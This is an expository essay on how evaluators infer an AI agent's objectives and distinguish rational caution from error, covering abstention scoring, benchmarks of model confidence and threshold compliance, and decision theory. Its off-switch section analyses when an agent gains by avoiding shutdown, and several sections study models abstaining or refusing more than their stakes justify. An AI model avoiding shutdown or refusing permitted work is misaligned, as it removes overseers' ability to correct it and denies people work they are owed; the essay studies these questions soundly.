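Abels and colleagues built a comparable model for language models, with a different list of errors. Besides β, it includes a discount rate, a probability of looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and a rate of purely random choices. They fitted these together with the agent's preferences, meaning the weight it gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. Three open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba played three games about sharing costs or resources.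 A small contribution to a common fund could mean that a model gave little weight to its partner's payoff, planned badly or discounted the future. Fitting everything at once makes it possible to weigh these explanations against each other. They also told each model its partner's strategy, which removed one source of doubt about its beliefs.

Like Shah and colleagues' work, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses tasks with known objectives, but it trains a system to infer objectives directly from behaviour, without fitting a decision rule first. The system can then learn to allow for mistakes that nobody listed, as long as the agent also makes them on new tasks.

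### The charge of just-so stories

Each extra kind of mistake a model allows for makes it more flexible, and a flexible enough model can fit any behaviour. In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made this criticism of Bayesian models of the mind, which explain perception and judgement as near-optimal inference from prior expectations and noisy evidence. They called many of these models "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales about how animals got their features. A modeller can adjust the expectations, the noise and the payoffs until almost any behaviour looks optimal, and Bowers and Davis argued that simpler models often predict the data just as well.

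Research on motion perception shows how this could happen. People tend to see low-contrast objects as moving more slowly than they really are. The Bayesian explanation is that people expect things to move slowly and rely more on this expectation when the evidence is poor. But some experiments found that at high speeds, low contrast makes objects seem faster. A modeller could accommodate this result by changing the assumed expectation or noise, even though it should have counted against the explanation.

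Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and colleagues replied in the same year that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood what the models are for. They argued that the Bayesian approach is a framework for building models and isn't itself a testable theory, but that each specific model makes predictions that can fail. They also denied that Bayesian modellers are generally committed to the view that people are optimal. This is a fair defence of the framework, but it protects a specific model only if the modellers fixed its details before seeing the results it is supposed to explain.

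Evaluators can explain away any odd choice by an AI agent, either by finding a belief that would make it optimal or by attributing it to carelessness. Carelessness is probably the more tempting explanation when the agent is supposed to have a particular objective. An evaluator convinced that an agent wants dollars can keep believing it after any number of refusals by lowering β, since at a β of 0 every sequence of choices is equally likely.

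### Safeguards

The first safeguard is to write down the candidate explanations, and what each one predicts, before looking at the choices. For the declined job, the list might be "wants dollars but slips", "wants dollars but underrates its chances" and "counts losses double". It should also include "none of these", along with how poorly the other explanations must fit before the evaluator accepts that answer. Abels and colleagues give their model starting assumptions that favour careful maximising unless the choices support something else. This makes it harder to excuse a bad choice as a slip, but raises the risk of mistaking a slip for a preference.

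Counting free parameters, the numbers that the evaluator adjusts to fit the data, helps avoid favoring a model just because it is more flexible. Imagine 100 choices to accept or decline a job. A model that treats each as a coin flip has a log-likelihood (the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual choices) of about −69. Suppose a model with dollars and a single β reaches −60, and adding a loss weight, a discount rate and a rate of random choices raises this to −58. Under a common standard, the Akaike information criterion, each extra parameter must improve the log-likelihood by more than one unit on average. The three extra parameters improve it by only two units, so the simpler model is preferable. If they had raised it to −50, the larger model would be preferable.

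The three-level model of mistakes had four adjustable parameters in the maze and five in the block task, while the Boltzmann baseline had one. All the models were tuned to the same human judgements they were meant to explain, so the three-level model's advantage could have depended on lucky settings. However, it beat the baseline across most of the settings tested, which makes overfitting an unlikely explanation.

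But parameter counts are a crude measure of flexibility. Steven Piantadosi showed in 2018 that a formula with one parameter can fit any scatter of points, by encoding the data in the parameter's decimal places. The count also leaves out anything the evaluator did by hand, such as trying five objectives and reporting only the one that fitted best.

Testing on new situations catches some of this hidden flexibility. Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model of memory, bias and habit to the players of their four-button game. In all 38 combinations of player and condition, the model predicted choices left out of the fitting better than a baseline based on how often each player made each choice. That baseline is easy to beat, but games simulated from the fitted models also matched how the players' final answers depended on the evidence, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

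Abels and colleagues went further and used a model fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without adjusting it, and it kept some of its predictive value. But when they fitted preferences to 15 tests of generosity and environmental concern, ten established and five they designed themselves, the results did not carry over to the games. The language models seemed to weigh their partner's payoff about as much as their own in the tests, but almost only their own in the games. Their preferences may have differed between the two settings, or the fitted model may have left out something that did. Either way, an evaluator who had relied on the tests would have expected more generosity than the language models showed in the games.

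An estimated objective could predict behaviour well in every new situation and still be wrong, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, different pairs of objective and decision rule can produce identical behaviour everywhere. So the evaluator also needs to check that the method recovers objectives that are already known. Abels and colleagues tried this by telling the language models what to care about. Overall, the estimates correlated strongly with the instructions, at 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. But when models were told to care only about the environment, which corresponds to a weight of 1, the average estimated weight was 0.99 in one game, 0.88 in another and 0.42 in the third. The models may not have followed the instruction in the third game, or the method may have misread their choices. The test can't show which, because the models' actual objectives were not known.

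Simulated agents avoid this ambiguity because the evaluator writes their objectives. Helzner's simulations showed that the method recovers an agent's consistency far better than its beliefs and utilities. They also exposed a weakness in simulation-based calibration, a popular check of whether a method's uncertainty ranges contain the true values as often as they should. Helzner's method passed even for beliefs and utilities, because ranges can pass this check and still be too wide to be useful, so the evaluator also has to look at their width.

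Evaluators also need to simulate agents that depart from the assumed rule. The evaluator who assumed a 90% weight on the second step would recover the value of a repair perfectly from simulated agents with that weight. Simulating some agents with a 50% weight would reveal the problem, because the method would give an estimate of 5.6 points for a repair whose value the evaluator had set at 10.

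## When caution is the best choice

An evaluator can excuse almost any refusal as caution, so it helps to know when caution is the best choice. A good agent can look too cautious compared with a reference model that only weighs probabilities against payoffs. Mistakes may be more harmful than the model's payoffs imply, waiting may bring useful information, losses may reduce what the agent can risk later, or the agent may have reason to doubt its own probabilities. In each case, the right amount of caution depends on something the evaluator can measure or change. If the agent's caution doesn't respond to that factor, it probably has another cause.

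### When a wrong answer costs more than silence

Suppose the client in the programming example raises the penalty for failed code from $1 to $3. With a 60% chance of success, accepting is now worth 0.60 × $1 − 0.40 × $3 = −$0.60, so refusing is the better choice.

Abstention, which means declining to answer or act when the rules permit it, follows the same arithmetic. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t ÷ (1 − t), where t is a number from 0 up to 1. An agent whose chance of being right is p can expect

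value of answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if the agent's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and an agent that is 60% confident can expect to score −0.6 by answering. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and the same agent can expect +0.2, as in the original job offer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the usual right-or-wrong grading, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, with this scoring rule. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. Right-or-wrong grading is the case where t = 0, and abstaining is then never the best response. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three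 attempts. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under right-or-wrong grading a guess earns about 0.003 points on average, while abstaining earns none.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading. One of the nine was SWE-bench, where an agent's software repair either passes the tests or fails. An agent that admits it couldn't find a repair gets the same zero as one that submits broken code. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but even there "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

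These benchmarks therefore count honest abstention as failure. If an agent is 30% confident in its answer and abstains, an evaluator who assumes the agent's objective is the benchmark score measures an expected shortfall of 0.3 points. But abstaining is an error only if that score is the agent's objective. Guessing on such a test isn't evidence of overconfidence either, because an agent that knew its chances perfectly and was trying to maximize its score would also guess.

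Kalai and colleagues also argue that this grading helps explain why language models state falsehoods so confidently, since developers optimise models to do well on these benchmarks. The proof that guessing is optimal is trivial, as they say. Their claim about causes is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models under different penalties.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small model on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, it abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones, and its wrong answers fell below 2%. A larger model trained on competition mathematics got 11.4% of problems wrong with no penalty. With a penalty of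 10, it got 2.75% wrong and abstained on about a third. An agent that is cautious about mistakes should behave this way, abstaining more when the penalty is higher and less on questions it is likely to get right.

When trained with a penalty of 20, the puzzle model ended up abstaining on everything. Even with such a severe penalty, this was much too cautious to score well on the objective it was trained on. A model that always abstains earns nothing, whereas the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues scored it with a penalty of 20.

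Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from an independent firm, provides figures for much stronger models. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty is 1 point and the threshold 50%. The firm also publishes what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

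The rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of holding back on the questions it failed to get right. After the firm launched this version in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In November the firm measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

In the October results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54 compared with Claude Fable 5.1's 46. These figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 22% of the questions wrongly, and that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. We can use these percentages to work out how many points per 100 questions the same answers would have earned at other thresholds.

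| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 50% | 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than the other model under right-or-wrong grading but much lower at a threshold of 75%. The second result might not hold if the model had been told about the higher penalty, because it might then have abstained more often.

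A low hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean good judgement. For example, a model might be certain to get 50 questions out of 100 right and have a 60% chance of being right on each of the others. If it answers everything, it gets 80 right and 20 wrong, for a net score of 60. Its hallucination rate is 100%, because it never abstains when it would be wrong. If it abstains on the 50 uncertain questions, its hallucination rate is zero but its net score is only 50. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but not one of the three best net scores, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It may be able to answer fewer questions correctly than its rivals, or it may be abstaining on questions it would have got right.

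Comparing accuracy can help to separate knowledge from caution. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. Abstaining more often can't raise accuracy, since it only gives up lucky guesses, so the newer model must also have known more. (These results come from an earlier version of the test that included easier questions, so they aren't comparable with the November figure.)

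According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the firm's overall index and avoiding hallucinations for 5%, so a wrong guess can lower a model's overall score. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream rankings to penalise wrong answers and every question to state its confidence threshold. Without a stated threshold, an agent has to guess how cautious the evaluator wants it to be, though a model may not follow the threshold even when it is stated.

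### When the agent can find out more

An agent is considering an irreversible change to a client's database. The change gains 10 points with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise loses 12, so making it now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 points on average. The agent can instead give up 1 point to run a test that shows in advance which outcome it will get. It then makes the change only if the test predicts a gain, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 points on average.

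The test saves the agent an average loss of 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points, so the agent should be willing to spend up to 4.8 points on it. If the agent were compared with a reference model that can only act or decline, the delay would instead appear as a shortfall of 1.2 points, plus the point spent on the test. The advantage of testing depends on the details, as the following variations show.

| Situation | Acting at once | Testing first |
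|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| The chance of success is 95% | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| The test is right 80% of the time | 1.2 | 2.84 |
| The test is right 60% of the time | 1.2 | 0.68 |
| The agent can undo a bad change, for a total loss of 2 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

With the test that is right 80% of the time, the agent makes the change only after a good result. The probability of making a good change is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and of making a bad one is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the expected value is 4.8 − 0.96 − 1 = 2.84. A test that is right only 55% of the time would be worthless even if it were free, because the agent would do better to make the change whatever the result.

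The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument in 1974 about building on wild land. A developer who waits can still build later, but one who builds can't restore the land, so waiting has a value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Caution makes sense when an action is hard to reverse, the agent is unsure of the result, and it can get information good enough to change its decision. If a perfect test deducts 1 point, testing gives the best expected score when the chance of success is between 10% and about 92%. Below that range the agent should decline, and above it the agent should go ahead without testing.

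An agent that is waiting for information should act on it when it arrives. If the agent spends resources on a test, gets a good result and still declines to act, it didn't trust the test or had some other reason for holding back.

### When a person has the information

The source of information can be a person. In 2016 the computer scientists Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell described the off-switch game, in which a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action to a person, who then either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's objective is to do whatever the person wants, but it has incomplete information about whether the person would want this action.

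Let U be the action's value to the person, and suppose it is again 10 with a probability of 0.6 and −12 otherwise. Acting without asking is worth 1.2 points and switching off is worth nothing. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. If asking costs a point of the person's time, deferring is worth 5 points, exactly as much as running the database test. In general,

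value of deferring = average of max(U, 0)

value of deciding alone = max(average of U, 0)

and deferring is never worth less than deciding alone, provided that asking is free and the person decides correctly. The robot leaves the off switch in the person's hands because doing so serves its own objective, and no separate rule has to tell it to obey.

The argument weakens if the person makes mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, and asking is free, deferring is worth

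0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e

Deferring is still better than acting alone, which has an expected value of 1.2 points, as long as the person errs less than about 44% of the time. But a robot that is 95% sure the action is good expects 8.9 points from acting alone, and should defer only if the person errs less than about 6% of the time. As a robot becomes more confident, it has less reason to defer, even if that confidence is mistaken. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a programming error in the robot's model of what people value can completely remove its incentive to accept shutdown.

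Deferring also differs from asking for advice, because the robot can ignore advice but not a veto. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being good and an expected value of 1.2 points. Advice from someone who is right 55% of the time does no harm, but giving that person a veto lowers the expected value to 1.14. Even a perfectly rational person can decide badly if they lack information that the robot has. In 2024, Andrew Garber and colleagues used this possibility to construct games in which a robot whose goal is to help still does better by avoiding shutdown.

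Above all, the argument assumes that the robot shares the person's objective. If the robot gains 10 points from finishing the task whatever the person thinks of it, deferring is worth 6 points to it and going ahead is worth 10. An evaluator who doesn't know an agent's objective therefore can't use the off-switch game to predict that the agent will defer, but can check whether an agent that does defer asks more often when it is unsure, when the person knows more, and when the action is hard to undo. An agent that asks permission before every trivial, reversible step wastes the person's time by the standard of this game.

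### When losses compound

An agent starts with $100 and can bet any share of its money, as often as it likes, with a 60% chance of winning each bet at even money. Each dollar it stakes gains 20 cents on average, so a reference model that maximises average wealth will stake everything every time. After ten bets, its average wealth is $619. But a single loss takes all its money, and the chance of at least one loss in ten bets is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. The average comes entirely from the 0.6% of cases in which it wins every bet and has $102,400.

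If the agent stakes a fixed share f each time, a win multiplies its money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, its money grows at a rate of

growth per bet = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest when f is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which follows from a formula John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. The table shows what happens to the $100 over 100 bets.

| Share staked each time | Average wealth | Median wealth |
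|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% | $5,050 | $749 |
| 40% | $220,000 | $78 |
| 100% | $8.3 billion | $0 |

An agent that stakes 40% ends up with far more on average than one that stakes 20%, but at least half the time it has less than it started with.

Staking 20% is the best choice for an agent that values each doubling of its money equally, and over a long enough run it almost certainly leaves the agent richer than any other fixed share would. But it isn't right for everyone. The economist Paul Samuelson objected for years to treating long-run growth as the proper goal for all investors. An agent that values every dollar equally and cares only about the average should stake everything and accept almost certain ruin. The evaluator therefore has to ask which objective the agent's owner has, though few owners would choose the last row of the table.

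This kind of caution should depend on how much of its money the agent has to risk. An agent with $100 has no such reason to refuse the original $1 programming job. An agent with only $2 would be risking half its money, and its expected log growth from accepting would be 0.6 × ln(1.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.5), or about −0.03, so refusing is better for growth. Accepting becomes better once the agent has more than about $2.60. If the owner resets the account to $2 every morning, a loss doesn't reduce what the agent can earn later, so the job is worth taking.

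*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) applies the same mathematics to animals choosing nest sites. In its example, 75% of seasons are sunny and the rest are rainy. A nest in the valley produces three offspring in a sunny season and none in a rainy one, because the valley floods. A nest on the plateau produces none in a sunny season and three in a rainy one. Each animal chooses once, without knowing the weather, and its offspring inherit its probability f of choosing the valley.

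A single animal does best in the valley, where its offspring survive 75% of the time. But a population that always nests there dies out the first time it rains. In a large population, a share f of the animals nests in the valley, so the population is multiplied by 3f in a sunny season and 3(1 − f) in a rainy one. Its long-run growth is

0.75 × ln(3f) + 0.25 × ln(3(1 − f))

which is highest when f is 0.75. The winning strategy is therefore probability matching. In a simulation that started with ten animals of each type, those that always chose the valley numbered 15.9 million after 13 generations, and none were left after the next. The matching type reached 174 million after 25 generations, compared with 7.2 million for animals that chose the valley 90% of the time.

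An observer who watched one matching animal would measure a clear shortfall, since its offspring survive only 62.5% of the time. The strategy works only because all the animals face the same weather. Brennan and Lo show that if the weather varied independently from nest to nest, a population that always chose the better site would grow fastest. The result also depends on how bad the bad outcomes are. If a nest in the wrong place still produced one offspring, always choosing the valley would again be the better strategy in this example.

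Brennan and Lo suggest that people and animals may have come to match probabilities this way. In the model, selection could produce the habit, but the model is highly simplified, with one decision per lifetime and no mutation. It also doesn't explain why people in experiments match less when they have a third option.

The difference between shared and independent risks also matters to a company that runs a thousand copies of one agent. If every copy builds on the same software library and someone finds a security flaw in it, all the clients are exposed at once, so the company might reasonably want some copies to use the second-best library. An evaluator who tested only one of those copies would see it pick the worse option for no apparent reason. Spreading the choices doesn't have this benefit when the copies face separate risks, such as each client's own chance of a hardware fault.

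### When the agent doubts its own probabilities

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its chances. But the 60% in the programming example comes from a record of similar jobs, and the new job may differ in ways the record doesn't cover. An agent can allow for this by choosing the option that does best under the least favourable probabilities it considers possible. If it thinks its chance of success could be anywhere between 45% and 75%, it values the $1 contract at $0.45 − $0.55 = −$0.10 and declines. If the range is 55% to 65%, it accepts. The maximin rule, which looks only at the worst outcome, is the extreme case in which the range runs from 0% to 100%.

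Robust control, which the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into macroeconomics, replaces the fixed range with a sliding penalty. The agent imagines an opponent who changes the probabilities to hurt it, but who pays more the further they move from the agent's own model:

robust value = lowest value, over all probabilities q, of (average payoff under q + distance of q from the agent's model ÷ c)

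The distance between the two sets of probabilities is relative entropy, which is larger when data would reveal the difference sooner. The number c measures how much the agent allows for its model being wrong. The results for the $1 contract at 60% are as follows.

| Worry (c) | Chance of success the opponent picks | Robust value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | $0.20 |
| 0.2 | 50% | $0.10 |
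| 0.5 | 36% | −$0.05 |
| 1 | 17% | −$0.27 |
| Unlimited | 0% | −$1.00 |

The agent declines once c exceeds about 0.41. It maximises its average payoff when it has no worry and follows the maximin rule when its worry is unlimited.

Critics say such rules can be far too cautious. An agent that follows the maximin rule will refuse the contract no matter how much evidence it sees, even after watching similar agents succeed on 600 of 1,000 similar jobs. If 60% is the true success rate, the agent gives up an average of $20 per hundred offers.

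Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, answers this objection by making the agent's concern about misspecification depend on the evidence. The agent has several candidate models of the world. It updates its belief in each in the usual way, calculates the robust value of an action under each, and averages the results. The value of c depends on how well the best model explains what the agent has seen, compared with unrestricted alternatives.

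Lanzani sets two requirements for such an agent. In the long run, it should do at least as well as the best safe guarantee, even if all its models are wrong. If one of its models is right, it should end up with no shortfall against the best choice. He proves that the agent can meet both requirements only by adjusting its worry according to a statistical comparison of how probable the models and their alternatives make the data. An agent that trusts its models completely fails to meet both requirements, as does one whose worry never changes.

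An agent can also react too strongly to failures. If the chance of success is 60%, two jobs in a row will still fail 16% of the time, so two failures are weak evidence against a model that predicts 60%. Lanzani considers agents that treat a short run of bad luck as a long-run failure. If their models are at all wrong, as most models are, these agents end up planning for the worst case. Agents that are too forgiving attribute every failure to chance and end up completely trusting the best of their models, even though it is wrong.

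Even an agent that correctly adjusts how much it worries about its models being wrong may never settle on one policy. Lanzani describes a central bank that starts with a conservative policy. Its models explain the effects of that policy well, so its worry fades and it tries a more aggressive one. The models explain those results badly, so the bank becomes worried again and returns to the conservative policy. An evaluator who compared the bank's choices without looking at its recent forecasts might conclude that it had no fixed objective.

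Distrust of a model is hard to distinguish from dislike of risk. The robust value of the contract is exactly what it would be worth to an agent that fully trusted the 60% but had the risk-averse objective −exp(−c × dollars). A single refusal therefore fits both explanations equally well. The agent's response to experience can separate them, because a long run of jobs that turn out as predicted should make a distrustful agent bolder, while an agent that only dislikes risk has no reason to change.

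## Changing the stakes to tell caution from error

An evaluator who can't tell why an agent declined a job can change the penalty for failure and see whether the agent's choices change as they would under rational caution. An agent that declined out of caution should accept the job once the penalty is low enough. One that declines every job from habit will still decline, and one that has miscalculated could do either.

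A cautious agent should never become more willing to act because the penalty rises, or less willing because its confidence rises. It should become more willing when an act is easier to undo, because a mistake then loses fewer points. The database change from the previous section gains 10 points or loses 12, so the agent should make it at once only if its confidence is above 12 ÷ 22, or 55%. If the agent can undo a bad change for a total loss of 2 points, the threshold drops to 2 ÷ 12, or 17%. An agent that is 40% confident and has no way to find out more should refuse the first version and accept the second.

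The penalty at which an agent changes its mind is also informative. The evaluator could keep the pay for the programming job at $1 and vary the penalty, then do the same with a lottery with a stated 60% chance of winning.

| Why the agent refused the job | Highest penalty it accepts for the job | Highest penalty it accepts for the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| It puts its chance of success at 45% | $0.82 | $1.50 |
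| It counts a lost dollar double | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Its objective heavily penalises writing code | None | $1.50 |
| It declines everything from habit | None | None |
| It miscalculates | No steady limit | No steady limit |

The first two explanations are almost impossible to tell apart using the job alone, but the lottery distinguishes them if the agent believes the stated odds.

### Running the test

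The evaluator first measures the agent's confidence, in a separate session and before mentioning any payoffs. Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities can shift when payoffs appear, which is a reason to measure confidence again at each penalty. Timing also matters for long tasks. When Barkan and colleagues asked models for their chance of success after every step of a software repair, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

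Next, the evaluator changes one factor at a time, keeping the tasks and wording the same. Before the first run, they should write down the predicted direction of change and, if possible, the predicted switching point. They also have to choose penalties that set thresholds both above and below the agent's confidence. If an agent is 60% confident, moving the threshold from 50% to 75% should change its choice, but moving it from 75% to 90% should not.

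Averages can hide inconsistent choices, so the evaluator also compares the agent's choices task by task. If the agent declines a job at a $1 penalty and accepts the same job at $3, it isn't applying a threshold to a fixed belief. Repeating the job a few times at each penalty shows how much of this inconsistency is random.

All of this assumes that the agent's stated confidence is close to whatever guides its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests this assumption on medical diagnoses. The models' stated probabilities often left out information that affected their decisions, but the omissions were small for the strongest models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a single estimated belief was enough to reconstruct the most capable models' responses to 16 prompts with high accuracy, and stated probabilities were fairly good measures of belief. Asking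 a capable model for its confidence is therefore a reasonable way to start.

### Whether choices follow confidence

Barkan and colleagues offered contracts on the same $1 terms as the programming job. In each of 512 trials, a model saw nine Python tasks one at a time, estimated its chance of success on each, and accepted or declined the contract. The researchers chose half the tasks from those that all the models could solve and half from those that none could. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that predicted every outcome correctly would average 50 cents per contract offered.

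To check whether each model's decisions followed its confidence, the researchers grouped the offers by how much the model had earned so far. In each group, they looked for the confidence level that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. These cutoffs correctly sorted nearly all of every model's decisions. The models chose roughly as rational agents would if their stated chances of success were right, but those chances were too high. Even after repeated failures, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

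The cutoffs also give an estimate of each model's attitude to risk. Suppose a model that has broken even so far accepts only when it states at least a 70% chance of success. It should be indifferent at exactly 70%, so a lost dollar must matter about 2.3 times as much to it as a gained dollar (0.7 ÷ 0.3). By this method, every model was risk-averse at every level of earnings.

The same cutoff could also reflect a correction for overconfidence. A model that states a 70% chance of success when the real chance is 50%, and has some sense of this, would be right to accept a fair bet only when its stated chance is at least 70%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour would fit this explanation. By the fifth contract it accepted only about half the offers, which is the ideal rate, although its stated confidence had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of high risk aversion, but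 the model may have learned to discount its own estimates. A lottery with stated odds could help distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence for rational choice is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers fitted the cutoffs to the decisions they were meant to explain, and almost any low cutoff will correctly classify the choices of a model that accepts nearly everything. Each model also gave its confidence and its decision in the same short reply, so it could have made one match the other. Because the penalty was always $1, the experiment shows that choices matched stated confidence but not whether they would have changed with the stakes.

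Changing a model's confidence is a stronger way to show that confidence drives its choices. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with multiple-choice questions about facts. They first had models answer 1,000 questions with no option to abstain. They measured confidence from the probability each model gave its chosen answer, corrected on a separate set of questions. They then asked the same 1,000 questions again with abstention as a fifth option.

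GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The researchers had measured its confidence before abstention was available, so the model could not have adjusted its confidence to justify abstaining. This confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than the difficulty of the question, its subject matter or how easily a search could find relevant material. At a confidence of about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

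For the causal step they used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity they could edit. They recorded that activity on questions where the model was confident and on questions where it wasn't, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions reduced abstention, and subtracting it increased abstention. Across the strengths they tried, the abstention rate ranged from 66.5% to 7.0%, compared with 28.2% without the edit.

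This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention and can be turned up or down, but it is less clear that this is purely confidence. The researchers sorted questions into "confident" and "unconfident" by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The difference they added may therefore include some plain inclination to choose the fifth option. In their statistical breakdown, they attribute about 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence, but they count a lower probability of abstaining as part of the shift in confidence.

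### Whether choices follow the stakes

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from a tenth of a point to 100 points. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, earned 1 point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining. The prompt gave the penalty but not the confidence threshold it implied, so a model had to work out, for example, that a 10-point penalty justifies answering only above about 91% confidence.

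Abstention and stated confidence hardly changed across this range. The steady confidence is reassuring, since the penalty has no bearing on whether an answer is right, but the steady abstention is concerning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models' choices at penalties of 10 or more agreed with their own stated confidence only 12–62% of the time.

The researchers then calculated what each model would have scored if a simple program had applied the right threshold to its stated confidence. At these high penalties, GPT-5-mini's loss, rescaled to a penalty of 10, would have fallen from 5.9 points per question to about 1. All ten models would have improved but still lost points, whereas always abstaining loses none. They would still have lost points because the average gap between their confidence and accuracy on this test was 47 to 85 percentage points. Wang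 and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty well but fail to act on it. On these questions, the models seem to have both misjudged their uncertainty and failed to act on it.

The result is harder to interpret because the prompt, after listing the scores, told the models to "provide your best answer in your own words". A model could reasonably take this as an instruction to answer, whatever the penalty. A second version also told the model to use its confidence to decide whether to abstain. This made almost no difference, but the second version still included the original instruction.

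Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of wording from the effect of stakes. The experiment used 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from four families of small open models. The prompt stated the threshold outright and told the model to abstain below it. It also gave the scores, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and the threshold itself, such as 0.75, for abstaining. (These scores lead to the same best choices as the penalties described in the previous section.)

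With a threshold of 75%, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, though a stricter threshold should raise it.

A high, flat rate of abstention doesn't prove that a model ignores the threshold. A model that is less than 50% confident about nearly everything should abstain at 50%, 75% and 90% alike. With the extra line, the final OLMo 3 checkpoint abstained on almost all of 500 questions, and when forced to answer those it had declined, it got only about a third right. But Moon also asked the checkpoints whether their own answers were correct and converted their responses into calibrated probabilities. Based on these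 probabilities, the average checkpoint should have answered 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold. Four other models abstained on only 38–66% of questions, so they could have abstained much more often, but they raised their rate by at most 3.4 points.

Comparing the choices question by question gives clearer evidence. Without the extra line, up to 40% of one checkpoint's questions had at least one reversal, where the model declined at one threshold and answered at a stricter one. The average across checkpoints was 13.5%. When Moon counted only explicit abstentions, reversals were rare outside the OLMo 3 family. No policy that follows the rule with fixed beliefs could produce a reversal, but some may be noise, and some could arise if a stricter threshold changed the model's belief about its answer.

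Moon also showed the checkpoints their own answer and stated the probability that it was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it themselves. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Poor estimates of their own accuracy therefore can't fully explain the low score, though some of the models partly relied on their own opinion of the answer instead of the stated probability.

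Larger models responded better when Kumaran and colleagues told them to answer only if they were more than a certain percentage confident. As this threshold rose from 0 to 100%, GPT-4o abstained more, as it should, and its earlier confidence and the stated threshold affected its choices about equally. But it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, yet it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

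Gemma barely responded to the same instruction, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. With that wording, Gemma responded to the threshold, so an evaluator who tried only the original instruction could easily have concluded that it couldn't.

### Why the results differ

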